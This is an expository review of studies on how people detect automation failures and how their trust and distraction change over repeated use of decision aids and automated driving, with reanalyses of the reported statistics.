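### The second wrong diagnosis

The first failure in a session usually comes when people are fresh but have had little practice at the task. To separate the effect of a failure being first from the effects of freshness and practice, researchers need two groups that experience a failure at the same point in the session, where only one group has had an earlier failure.

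*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment of this kind with 88 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the cause and repaired the fault if the student confirmed. Before confirming, students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had two smaller tasks.

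The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. For half of the students, this was the aid's first mistake. The other half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before | Final error was the first | Final error was the second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about 30 minutes) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
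| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had never seen the aid fail were about four times as likely to accept the wrong diagnosis as those who had. This is fairly direct evidence for the detection claim, but it is based on 11 mistakes. The published test gives a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test is better suited to such small counts and gives about 0.05.

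The researchers had warned all the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The students had also practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and passed a test. So neither a lack of warning nor a lack of basic skill explains much of the difference.

An earlier failure did make students check more thoroughly. In the two-hour groups, students who had met a failure at the start looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. They therefore skipped about a third as large a share of the readings (2.6% instead of 8.0%).

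But 5 of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, according to a fuller account of the experiment, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Four of these five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. These students had apparently come to click through the readings as a routine, which a researcher who only counted clicks would have recorded as careful monitoring.

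The share of people who accept a first wrong diagnosis varies a lot between experiments. It was 21% in one study that Bahner and colleagues published in 2008 and 75% in another. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, up to half of the students accepted the first wrong diagnosis. The 20% in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how often operators would miss a first failure elsewhere.

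Bahner and colleagues also found that people who had never experienced a failure, for instance in training, more often relied on the aid without checking it properly. This supports letting operators practise with failing automation, as Manzey and colleagues recommend. It also means that researchers studying how people handle a first failure can't let them experience one beforehand.

### Why might the first failure be harder?

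There are at least four possible reasons, and they lead to different predictions about the next failure.

People may expect automation to work perfectly until they see it fail. If so, one failure would end that belief permanently, and people would handle the next failure much better even if it came a year later.

A failure surprises people because they have not seen one recently, so a later failure should surprise them again after a long enough period without one.

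A driver who has never taken over in an emergency may also be slow or clumsy because she lacks practice. A single failure gives her only a few seconds of practice, so she should improve gradually over many failures, and her skill may fade between them.

Ordinary learning could also be enough. Suppose a person estimates the share of events in which the automation fails as

estimated failure share = (failures seen + 1) / (events seen + 2)

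After 20 successes, the estimated failure rate is 1/22, or 4.5%. A failure raises it to 2/23, or 8.7%, and a second failure right after that raises it to 3/24, or 12.5%. The first failure almost doubles the estimate, while the second increases it by less than half. But if 20 more successes follow the first failure, the estimate falls to 2/43, or 4.7%, and the person has little more reason to be careful than before the first failure.

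| Cause | Next failure comes soon | Next failure comes much later |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of perfection | Much better response | Much better response |
| Surprise | Better response | About as bad as the first |
| Lack of practice | Slightly better response | Slightly better, unless the skill has faded |
| Ordinary learning | Better response | Little or no improvement |

The spacecraft experiment gives mixed evidence about these causes. After five correct diagnoses, an earlier failure cut the share of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis from 27% to 0%. After 20, it cut the share only from 14% to 9%. The benefit of an earlier failure therefore seems to fade, which would fit surprise or ordinary learning, but with 22 students per group, this pattern could easily be chance. However, students who had met an early failure kept checking more thoroughly throughout the two hours, even as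 their trust recovered, which fits a lasting change in their expectations.

Drivers in a more recent simulator study went back to their old habits sooner. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people each took three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, with YouTube videos to watch on a tablet. On the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. People who met these swerves early in the drive watched the road more when the car failed, but by the end they watched it no more than at the start.

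The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The students in the spacecraft simulation were told to check every diagnosis, while drivers of a Level 3 car are allowed to watch a video. Checking was also part of a task the students had trained for. If the commuter resembles the drivers more than the students, one failure might make her attentive for minutes rather than months, but neither experiment followed people for months.

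Sanchez's dissertation provides some support for the role of expectations. Participants steered a simulated agricultural vehicle for an hour while a collision-avoidance system monitored for obstacles. They could press the space bar to check for obstacles themselves. The system's errors came in the first half-hour, in the second half-hour or throughout.

Sanchez compared how many people checked the system in the 15 seconds before and after each error. Most errors produced no clear increase, and people seemed to change their behaviour gradually. The one notable increase followed a first error that came after 30 error-free minutes. Sanchez suggests that the other groups didn't expect much of the system at their first error, since many of them were already checking it in the opening minute.

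Volunteers in a laboratory may well be suspicious at first, because they know the researchers want to observe something. A failure in the fifth minute then confirms their suspicion. An experiment with early, frequent failures could therefore find no first-failure effect even if ordinary users, who have had months to lose their suspicion, would show a large one.

### What an average hides

Most experiments on monitoring report the average share of failures that people detect. Suppose that 40% of people catch the first failure and 85% catch each later one. If everyone meets ten failures, the average is

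(40% + 9 × 85%) / 10 = 80.5%

The average describes people who have already had a warning from at least one earlier failure. Someone who meets a rare failure in ordinary use has usually had no such warning, so the 40% detection rate applies to her. The experimenter would report that people miss about one failure in five, when people like her miss three in five.

The same people would also produce different averages depending on how many failures the experimenter scripted. The average would be 62.5% with two failures, 76% with five, and almost 83% with 20. A researcher comparing a group given one failure with a group given ten would find detection rates of 40% and 80.5%. That could look like a prevalence effect, but in this example the rates differ only because nine-tenths of the second group's failures weren't their first.

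The 40% and 85% are invented, but the spacecraft experiment allows a similar calculation, since 80% of students rejected the first wrong diagnosis and 95% the second. If 95% had also rejected each of eight more, the average rejection rate over the ten failures would be about 94%. The miss rate would then appear to be about 6%, less than a third of the 20% rate at the first failure.

The rarer failures are in ordinary use, the larger the share that are first failures. Suppose that a driver keeps a car for five years and uses the automation for 250 hours a year, or 1,250 hours in total. If serious failures are independent and occur once in 1,000 hours on average, she can expect 1.25 failures and has a 71% chance of at least one. Across many such drivers, 0.71 / 1.25, or 57%, of all serious failures would be the driver's first with that car. At one failure in 10,000 hours, the share would be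 94%. In an experiment with ten failures per person, it is 10%.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the first failure separately, but then they have only one observation per person. If 8 of 20 participants catch it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

Comparisons of good and bad advice raise the same difficulty. According to Manzey and colleagues, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied several kinds of decision aid in a simulated command-and-control task. Wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than they were without an aid, most of all when the aid recommended one specific option. That comparison measures the overall harm from wrong advice, but the first piece of wrong advice has to be analyzed separately to learn whether it does the most harm.

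### Does the first failure cost more trust?

In the spacecraft experiment, trust fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and less sharply after the second. The students rated their trust only between the half-hour blocks and at the end. Those who met a failure at the start saw five correct diagnoses before the next rating, so their immediate loss of trust was probably larger than the ratings show.

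However, these students had less trust to lose the second time. Their ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover and never reached those of students who had seen no failure. In the simple model of trust used earlier, each failure removes the same fraction of a person's current trust. If the fraction is a fifth, a person whose trust is 0.9 loses 0.18 and a person whose trust is 0.6 loses 0.12. The first failure would then lower trust by more points because trust is usually high when it happens, even if people have no special reaction to a first failure.

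Earlier studies disagreed about whether the first failure damages trust more if it comes late, after a long run of successes. Ebinger and colleagues argue that the results differed because the studies measured trust differently. One study used a questionnaire at the end of the interaction and found that late failures did more damage. Another added up changes in trust during the interaction and found that early failures did more damage.

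A made-up example shows how both results can come from the same reaction. Suppose people rate their trust eight times. Their trust starts at 6, drops to 4 after a failure, and then rises by half a point at each rating until it is back at 6.

| Failure comes after | The eight ratings | Average | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 1 | 6, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Rating 7 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4 | 5.75 | 4 |

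Both failures lowered trust by exactly two points, but the early one looks worse when researchers compare average ratings, and the late one looks worse when they compare final ratings. Frequent ratings, such as those Yang and colleagues collected, let researchers measure the drop immediately after each failure instead.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment, reported in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, in which 364 people watched an AI system label 14 images for either military security or social media moderation. The system made at most one mistake, so any mistake was a first failure. The mistake was always a false alarm, in which the system labelled something harmless as dangerous, and it came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

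| Severity | Mistake first | Mistake last | Random point | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor mistake barely affected final trust, whenever it came. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake lowered final trust by 0.42 points if it came first and 0.68 points if it came last. Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most, especially in the military setting.

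Freel and colleagues have weaker evidence that a late mistake is worse than an early one of the same severity. They list no significant comparison between those two groups. The difference was 0.26 points, and if participants were spread evenly over the conditions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 0.5. When the researchers left out participants who had seen no mistake, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

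Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that a late failure lowers trust more when it happens. People who saw the mistake first then saw 13 correct labels before they rated anything. One of them wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Those who saw the mistake last had no chance to change their minds. Freel and colleagues name recency and the lack of a chance to repair trust as likely explanations.

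Ebinger and colleagues measured the loss of trust directly by asking for ratings shortly before and after the car swerved. Trust fell by an average of 30.9% when the failure came early in the drive and 34.6% when it came late. The difference was not significant, but with 20 people per group, the study could have missed a fairly large one. The data are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by anywhere from 12 percentage points less than an early one to 19 points more.

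At motorway speed, "early" meant about two minutes into the drive and "late" about ten. All participants had just completed a drive in heavy rain in which the car swerved slightly four times. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the automation, but the large swerve may still not have felt like a first failure.

On this evidence, a late first failure leaves people with less trust at the end of a session than an early one, mostly because they have no time to recover. It doesn't clearly reduce trust more at the moment it happens. Nobody in these experiments had seen more than two hours of faultless operation, so we can't infer how much trust the commuter would lose from a first failure after 125 hours.

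### A later failure can still be the first of its kind

Failures also differ in what goes wrong, and this can matter more than their order. In the image experiment, the gap between a severe and a minor mistake at the end was 0.58 points, more than twice the gap between a severe mistake at the end and one at the beginning. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, found that an aid lost more trust when it missed targets that people could easily spot themselves than when it missed difficult ones. If the first failure in an experiment is obvious and the later ones are subtle, trust will fall most after the first even if order has no effect. Putting the subtle failures first could hide a real first-failure effect.

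Sanchez tested what happens when the kind of failure changes. Nearly all of the collision-avoidance system's errors were false alarms for some participants and missed obstacles for others, but the last error was always of the opposite kind. Only 17 of 140 people (12%) caught that last error, compared with 54% for the other errors. Tiredness at the end of an hour may explain some of the drop, but it would have to set in very suddenly to explain a drop this large.

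People adapted to the kind of error they had already seen. Those who had met many false alarms learned to double-check alarms and to relax when the system was silent, so they were badly prepared when it missed an obstacle.

Failures in training may therefore protect people mainly against similar failures. The same limit applies to the averaging example, because the tenth failure in an experiment is easy to catch only if it resembles the previous nine.

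The commuter's experience with worn lane markings is just as narrow. If her car fails to brake for a stopped lorry on a motorway with fresh lane markings, that will be another first failure for her.

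## What changes when people drive with automation repeatedly?

People who drive with automation on several days usually come to trust it more over the first few drives, and then their trust changes little. If they are free to do other things, they also look at the road less. How well they respond to a failure seems to depend on what happened in earlier drives. In two simulator studies in Munich, drivers whose car had always worked smoothly reacted later to a silent failure than drivers whose car had regularly asked them to take over. An experiment with frequent takeover requests may therefore make its participants more alert than the hypothetical commuter, though the Munich groups also differed in other ways.

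### Trust rises quickly, then slowly

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reported on 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control and drove a test car with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose along a power function and levelled off after about the fifth drive, according to *The Interaction Gap* (Hunter, Konishi and colleagues).

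A power function rises steeply at first and then ever more slowly, but it never stops rising. In its simplest form,

trust after n drives = trust after the first drive × nᵇ

Suppose trust is 4 on a seven-point scale after the first drive and b is 0.1. Trust then rises to 4.7 after five drives, 5.0 after ten and 6.5 after 125, the number the commuter makes in half a year. Over the first ten drives alone, it would seem to be levelling off. The exponent is invented, and the real curve may flatten sooner, but ten drives are too few to tell whether trust has stopped rising or only slowed down.

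Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) studied more people over a shorter period in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*. Forty-nine drivers made the same simulated commute on five consecutive days, with about 20 minutes of Level 3 automation each time. On most days, the car gave 60 seconds' notice before handing back control at the end of the dual carriageway. On the fourth day, bad weather caused an emergency handover, with an urgent alarm and only ten seconds' notice.

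Trust averaged 5.4 out of 7 on the first day and was higher on each of the last three days than on the second. It did not drop after the emergency, either that day or the next. In Mishler's experiment, a single takeover request lowered trust for the rest of the session. One possible reason for the difference is that Large and colleagues had told their drivers they might have to take over. This fits Kraus and colleagues' finding that advance information can prevent such a drop. But every driver met the emergency, so we cannot tell whether trust would have risen further without it.

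The emergency did affect answers to another questionnaire, in which drivers rated how much the situation demanded of them. Their ratings jumped on the fourth day and were still higher on the fifth than on any of the first three, so drivers can apparently find a car more demanding to drive without trusting it less.

In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) invited 30 drivers to six sessions in a simulated Level 3 car. Trust peaked in the fourth session and then fell slightly. Between the first and last sessions, agreement with the statement "I trust the system" rose by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

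That simulator study was part of L3Pilot, a European project that tested Level 3 and Level 4 prototypes. The project's report, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, covers two more studies of repeated use. One was part of the project's road tests of prototypes. The other, which Zerbe (2021) described in *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles*, took place in real traffic in a car that seemed to drive itself at up to 130 km/h while a hidden second driver controlled it. The project report concludes that people who used automated driving on several trips got used to it and gained trust. The hidden driver let researchers study a polished system before one existed, but participants in that car were learning to trust a competent human's driving.

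All of these people had far less experience than the commuter. Even in the study by Metz and colleagues, each person drove for at most eight hours, which the commuter would reach in eight working days.

### Behaviour changes more than the ratings do

Drivers in the same study changed their behavior more than the 0.3-point rise in trust would suggest. They spent 32% of the automated driving time in the first session on activities that occupied their hands, such as using a phone, and 63% in the last. The share of time they looked at the road fell from 30% to 20% by the fourth session and then stayed there.

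Drivers in the study by Large and colleagues also looked at the road for about a third of the time on Monday and less than a fifth on Friday. The emergency handover had taken place the day before, on Thursday, so the alarm had not returned their attention to its Monday level.

Part of this change may come from novelty wearing off. In *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles* (Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary, 2021), eight people rode in a Level 4 car on a Swedish test track twice, a week apart. They were exhilarated on the first ride. On the second, they felt more neutral, turned sooner to reading and other activities, and looked away from the road more. A study of eight people is weak evidence of the effect's size, but it suggests that a single session partly measures people's reactions to something new.

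These drivers all used Level 3 or Level 4 systems, so looking away from the road was not complacency. But drivers in four-week field trials of Level 2 systems also became more distracted over time.

### Practice helps with steering but less with reacting

Repeated drives can also improve drivers' skills. On the first day of Large and colleagues' study at Nottingham, drivers who had just taken over drifted more than two metres to the left on average, and they were still partly outside their lane after ten seconds. On the second and third days, they needed about eight seconds to get back into it. On the last two days they stayed in their lane, and they steered most steadily right after the emergency. Large and colleagues suspect that the alarm had made them concentrate.

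Metz and colleagues found no comparable improvement. Each driver received 14 takeover requests in the four shorter sessions, or six to seven per hour, with 15 seconds to respond. They usually had control after three to four seconds. They were slightly slower in the second session, and experts who watched the videos saw no significant change in how well drivers handled the situations. The tasks may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement, since drivers rated only 7 of 433 takeovers as dangerous.

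Drivers learned to use advance information. The navigation system announced exits and motorway junctions before the takeover request, and drivers often took control at the announcement. After the first session, they rated takeovers in which they had acted early as less critical. Acting early is useful for a planned exit, but it gives drivers no practice with unannounced failures.

In a larger study with 61 drivers, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) compared Level 3 with Level 4. The Level 3 half was apparently the sample from the 2020 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Drivers' attention changed in much the same way at both levels, but according to Woerle (2021), reaction times to takeover requests became longer over the sessions only in the Level 4 group, without a change in how well people took over. That makes sense if people learn the consequences of a delay. At Level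 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop, so it matters little if a driver finishes reading a paragraph before responding.

### Drivers forget limits they never meet

Before a study, researchers usually tell participants what the system can't do. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a work on how drivers learn to use in-vehicle automation, suggests that this knowledge fades quickly if nothing confirms it. Drivers who had been correctly informed about a system's limits did less of their other task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers who had not been informed did so only after they had encountered the limits themselves, and their trust declined because the failures were unexpected.

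Drivers tended to forget limits of the system that they had heard about but never encountered. By the second trial, they were already less aware of the situations where those limits applied.

The commuter may have read in the manual that her car doesn't always brake for stationary vehicles. If the car has never failed to brake for one, she may no longer take the warning into account six months later. A study participant who heard the same warning ten minutes ago probably does. Recent instructions, like frequent failures, can therefore make participants more careful than ordinary users.

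### A smooth system and one that often asks for help

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich examined the effect of earlier events more directly in two simulator studies published together in 2026. Participants used a Level 2 system on five 25-minute commutes through a city, with one or two days between drives. The researchers asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make themselves comfortable. A phone holder and a tablet with quizzes and videos were within reach. Before every drive, the researchers reminded participants that they had to monitor the car.

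A camera system partly enforced this by warning drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute.

The first study had 22 participants (the smooth group), and the car handled everything correctly until near the end of their last drive. In the second study, 23 other people (the limits group) met five system limits per drive, such as certain left turns, a postal van blocking part of the lane, or heavy rain. Each time, the car sounded a takeover request, and the automation switched off four seconds later. The limits group received 25 requests in about two hours of driving, or about 12 an hour.

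Both groups met the same silent failure about 19 minutes into the fifth drive. The car approached a construction barrier in its lane, with a 10 km/h speed sign 50 metres before the barrier. The car didn't slow down or change lanes, and the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| | Smooth group | Limits group |
|---|---|---|
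| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 (42%) | 4 (27%) |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

In the smooth group, 36% of all drivers came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, compared with 17% in the limits group. A randomly chosen driver from the limits group would also have reacted sooner than one from the smooth group about two times in three.

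Trust was lower in the limits group. In both groups it rose slightly during most drives and fell after the silent failure, but the failure affected it less in the limits group. In the Nottingham study, a takeover request with ten seconds' notice had not reduced trust. The Munich researchers think the results differ because their study had more requests and gave less notice.

Both groups looked away from the road for about 20% of the time in every drive, presumably because the camera system left little room for change. The limits group's advantage therefore did not come from watching the road for longer overall. The smooth group's glances away from the road seemed to get longer over the first four drives, and the limits group seemed to have fewer glances of more than 1.5 seconds, but the researchers did not test these differences statistically. A few long glances can matter more than many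 short ones, because a driver who looks away for four seconds just as she passes the sign has less than two seconds left when she looks up.

The limits group looked at the instrument panel more often, which the researchers interpret as better monitoring. It may also mean these drivers had learned to watch the panel for the next takeover request, which appeared there as a text message. Watching the panel would not have helped with the silent failure, because it gave no sign that anything was wrong.

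If the takeovers kept people alert, many laboratory experiments underestimate how late ordinary users respond. Participants who get several requests or failures an hour resemble the limits group, while commuters are more like the smooth group. Testing only the limits group would have given a rate of about one driver in six coming close to a crash, when the rate in the smooth group was more than one in three.

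### Does the comparison support that conclusion?

The result could partly be due to chance. The difference in reaction times was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.039). The differences in the table are not significant on their own. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17 for the number of drivers who intervened only after the sign and about 0.19 for the number who came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. A difference of one crash is almost no evidence of an effect.

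The researchers also did not assign people to the groups at random. They tested the smooth group from March to May 2024 and the limits group from September to November. They used the same simulator and recruited people in the same way, but the groups may have differed in driving skill or caution. The limits group had 20 men and 3 women, with an average age of 28, so even a solid result might not hold for drivers in general.

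Even if the limits did cause the faster reactions, alertness is only one possible explanation. By the time of the failure, people in the limits group had taken over more than 20 times at four seconds' notice. They had practised finding the wheel and pedals quickly, and the drivers at Nottingham improved their steering after far fewer takeovers. They had also learned that this car could not always get round an obstacle in its lane, and a construction barrier looks enough like a badly parked van for that lesson to carry over. A different kind of failure, such as a missed red light, would be a better test of general alertness.

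Signal detection theory distinguishes recognising a failure from being ready to act on little evidence. Eight people in the limits group and three in the smooth group took over before they reached the speed sign. The car had not yet done anything wrong, so these drivers can't have noticed the failure. They may have seen the barrier ahead and decided not to wait, or had another reason for taking over. This is good driving, but it may reflect a greater willingness to take over rather than better monitoring. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often each group took over when the automation was working properly.

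The limits in Munich were announced, whereas many experiments on complacency use silent failures. Before the study, the researchers thought that announced limits might make drivers less careful, because they could come to rely on a warning. The result suggests the opposite, which makes it more informative than an expected result would have been. But we can't tell from it how 25 silent failures would have affected drivers. They might have kept drivers even more alert, or led them to switch the system off.

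The study's design probably reduced the difference between the groups. In the last drive, before the failure, the smooth group's glances away from the road became shorter again, about as short as in the second drive. The researchers suggest that participants knew it was their final session and expected something unusual after four drives without incident. Commuters have no final session to make them suspicious. The barrier was also easy to see, and the drivers were travelling at city speed. If people still reacted late under these conditions, users of a smooth system on an ordinary day may well do worse.

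The result points in the same direction as the spacecraft experiment described earlier, in which students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The Munich studies also indicate that announcing a system's limits may have a similar effect, which can carry over from one day to the next. A system that runs smoothly probably makes drivers respond later, though this is not established.

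A stronger test would randomly assign people to groups and add a third group that experiences silent failures in every drive. It would also need more people, about 80 per group by the sample-size formula used earlier, to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 36% and 17%. With three groups and five drives per person, that is about 1,200 sessions, which helps explain why so few researchers have studied repeated use.

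### What happens to trust between drives

Trust can also change while drivers are away from the automation. In the Munich study, it fell slightly during the one or two days between drives, with the largest drops after the early drives. Researchers who measure trust only after each drive, as Beggiato and colleagues did, can't detect these drops.

Hunter and colleagues studied a longer break, with 25 people supervising a simulated Level 2 car in two sessions a week apart. Each session had a tutorial and four drives of about seven minutes, with ten junctions per drive. The car braked abruptly at none, two or four of the junctions in each drive, which the researchers counted as unreliable behaviour. Each session had eight abrupt stops in total, or about 17 per hour of driving, so failures were frequent in this study too.

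Trust rose during the first session for 17 people and fell for 7. A week later, 12 of the 17 trusted the car less, and 6 of the 7 trusted it more. The correlation between the change during the session and the change during the week was −0.57. Hunter and colleagues conclude that people forget some of the trust or distrust they gained and move back towards their original attitude.

However, a correlation like this can appear even if nobody forgets anything, because both changes are calculated using the rating at the end of the first session. If someone rates the car too high then, trust seems to rise during the session and fall during the week. If people's real trust never changed and each rating contained random error of the same typical size, the expected correlation would be −0.5, which is close to the correlation the researchers found.

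Some of the changes were probably real. If so, random error would produce a weaker correlation, and forgetting could explain the rest. A comparison group that filled in the questionnaire again after a ten-minute break would have shown how much of the reversal was due to the week in between. The small average drops in Munich are better evidence of forgetting, because random errors should cancel out in an average.

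Trust seems to last, at least in part, over much longer gaps. Hunter and colleagues describe a study by Hartwich and colleagues in which trust did not differ significantly between the end of a simulator drive and a second visit eight weeks later. The automation in that study had worked perfectly. On the second visit, participants were also about to ride in a real car, which may have raised or lowered their ratings.

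Qu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, measured trust again four months after their simulator experiments. Trust had risen during the experiments and then dropped, but it was still higher than before people had used the system. A few hours of experience can therefore affect trust for months, even without further use.

Gaps of a night or a weekend probably make little difference to a commuter who drives almost every day. Gaps matter more for someone who uses automation only in a hire car on holiday. That driver may still have much of the trust gained the year before, but the car may be a different model with different limits.

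## What happens over weeks and months of ordinary use?

Over their first weeks with partial automation, many drivers spend more time eating, grooming or handling a phone, and some take their hands off the wheel more. In a four-week trial, however, one group was distracted about a third of the time from the start and stayed at that level. Beyond two months, the evidence comes mostly from interviews and a study of railway signallers. Hardly any of it records what people do when the automation fails badly.

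### A proposed time course

In the paper on their six simulator sessions, Metz and colleagues quote a proposed timetable for how drivers adapt to a new system.

| Time since first use | Phase |
|---|---|
| The first day, with one to six hours of use | First encounter |
| Up to three or four weeks | Learning |
| From the first month to the sixth | Trust |
| The second half of the first year | Adjustment |
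| The second year | Readjustment |

By this timetable, the hypothetical commuter reaches the end of the trust phase after six months, and her habits will keep changing for at least six more.

The evidence is thinner for each later phase. Metz and colleagues' own simulator drives totaled only about six hours per person. The field trials of commercially available cars described below end after four to eight weeks, when the trust phase has barely begun. The last two phases are therefore closer to hypotheses than findings.

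The timetable is also in days rather than hours of use. After four weeks, someone who uses lane centring for an hour every working day has 20 hours of experience, while someone who tries it for ten minutes twice a week has 80 minutes. If people adapt by using a system, these two drivers could be in different phases after the same four weeks.

### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers around Boston and filmed them for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring and requires hands on the wheel.

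The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did so about as often as in manual driving, or less.

The size of the increase is uncertain. IIHS first announced that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist, but then found errors in the video coding. According to the correction notice on IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

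*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again (group A) and added two groups, B with ten drivers and C with nine. It compared the first two weeks with the last two, using only footage from motorways and similar roads. Its broadest measure of distraction covers handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming and reaching for things.

The table gives odds ratios for this measure, with 95% confidence intervals. The odds are the share of time a driver was distracted divided by the share of time she wasn't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

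| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, second half against first | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Manual driving, second half against first | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, first half | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, second half | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

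Distraction with Pilot Assist rose from 5.7% to 18.8% of the time in group A and from 7.4% to 24.7% in group B, though the interval for group A just includes 1. Group C showed no similar rise, starting at 31.8% and ending at 33.7%.

The groups also behaved differently. In group A, the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were 9.55 times as high in the second half as in the first (2.73–33.4), and 17.4 times as high as in manual driving (3.44–87.9). The "17 times" in the IIHS notice may be the comparison with manual driving. Group B almost never let go of the wheel, but the odds of eating, grooming and similar tasks rose 24-fold (7.18–78.0), while use of electronics fell (0.40, 0.29–0.56). Group C drove hands-free far more often with Pilot Assist than without it throughout the month, with no significant change over time.

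### A month can mean sixteen minutes

These ratios come from very little driving with Pilot Assist. The averages below are the hours in the analysed footage divided by the number of drivers.

| Group | Pilot Assist per driver, first half | Pilot Assist per driver, second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| B | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| C | 2 hours | 53 minutes |

The drivers' total use was higher, because the researchers left out other roads, speeds below 25 mph and footage too dark to code. Still, if we count hours of use, even group C's average of just under three hours falls within the timetable's "first encounter" phase.

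The large ratios for groups A and B come from a few minutes of video. In the second half, group A used Pilot Assist for about one hour and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, which is less than four minutes for all ten people together. Group B's 24-fold increase is based on about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities, in roughly two dozen episodes, so one person eating a meal could change that ratio a good deal.

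This may also explain the result for group C, whose drivers used Pilot Assist for longer in the first two weeks than those in groups A and B did in all four. If people relax after about an hour of use, group C's drivers would have relaxed during the first two weeks, and comparing those weeks with the last two would not show the change. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) favour a similar explanation in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They suggest that a lot of driving on roads where the system works well may have led to distraction sooner, and add that they had not expected this.

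Several other things changed between the groups, however:

- A software update in June 2017, before group B, kept the lane centring active in places where it used to drop out. Another in July 2018, before group C, made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent.
- In training, groups A and B heard mostly about how the systems worked and where their limits lay. Group C heard about their benefits.
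- Volunteers for groups A and B commuted five days a week with at least 30 minutes of motorway each way. For group C, the requirement was at least 100 miles of motorway a week.

The training could matter as much as the hours of use. Earlier experiments showed that people who have just heard about a system's limits are more careful, and group C had less reason to be careful. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan said the team could not be sure the software explained the differences.

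The third of driving time that group C's drivers spent distracted can include time when they were looking at the road, because the measure counts holding a phone as distraction wherever the driver is looking. They held a phone for 9.0% of all driving time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B.

### Is it the automation or the car?

A driver may start eating behind the wheel because she trusts the lane centring, because she has got used to a borrowed car, or because she has forgotten the cameras. The last two should affect manual driving as well, and in groups A and C distraction did rise in manual driving. One way to allow for this is to divide the change with Pilot Assist by the change without it:

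- Group A: 3.28 / 1.39 ≈ 2.4
- Group B: 4.37 / 0.87 ≈ 5.0
- Group C: 0.91 / 1.53 ≈ 0.6

By this rough calculation, growing comfort with the car accounts for some of the rise in group A and none of it in group B. The results for adaptive cruise control alone are consistent with this. In the same cars, distraction rose by factors of 1.15, 1.75 and 1.15, and all three intervals include 1. So the increase in groups A and B probably has something to do with lane centring, although the intervals are wide and it could easily be due to chance.

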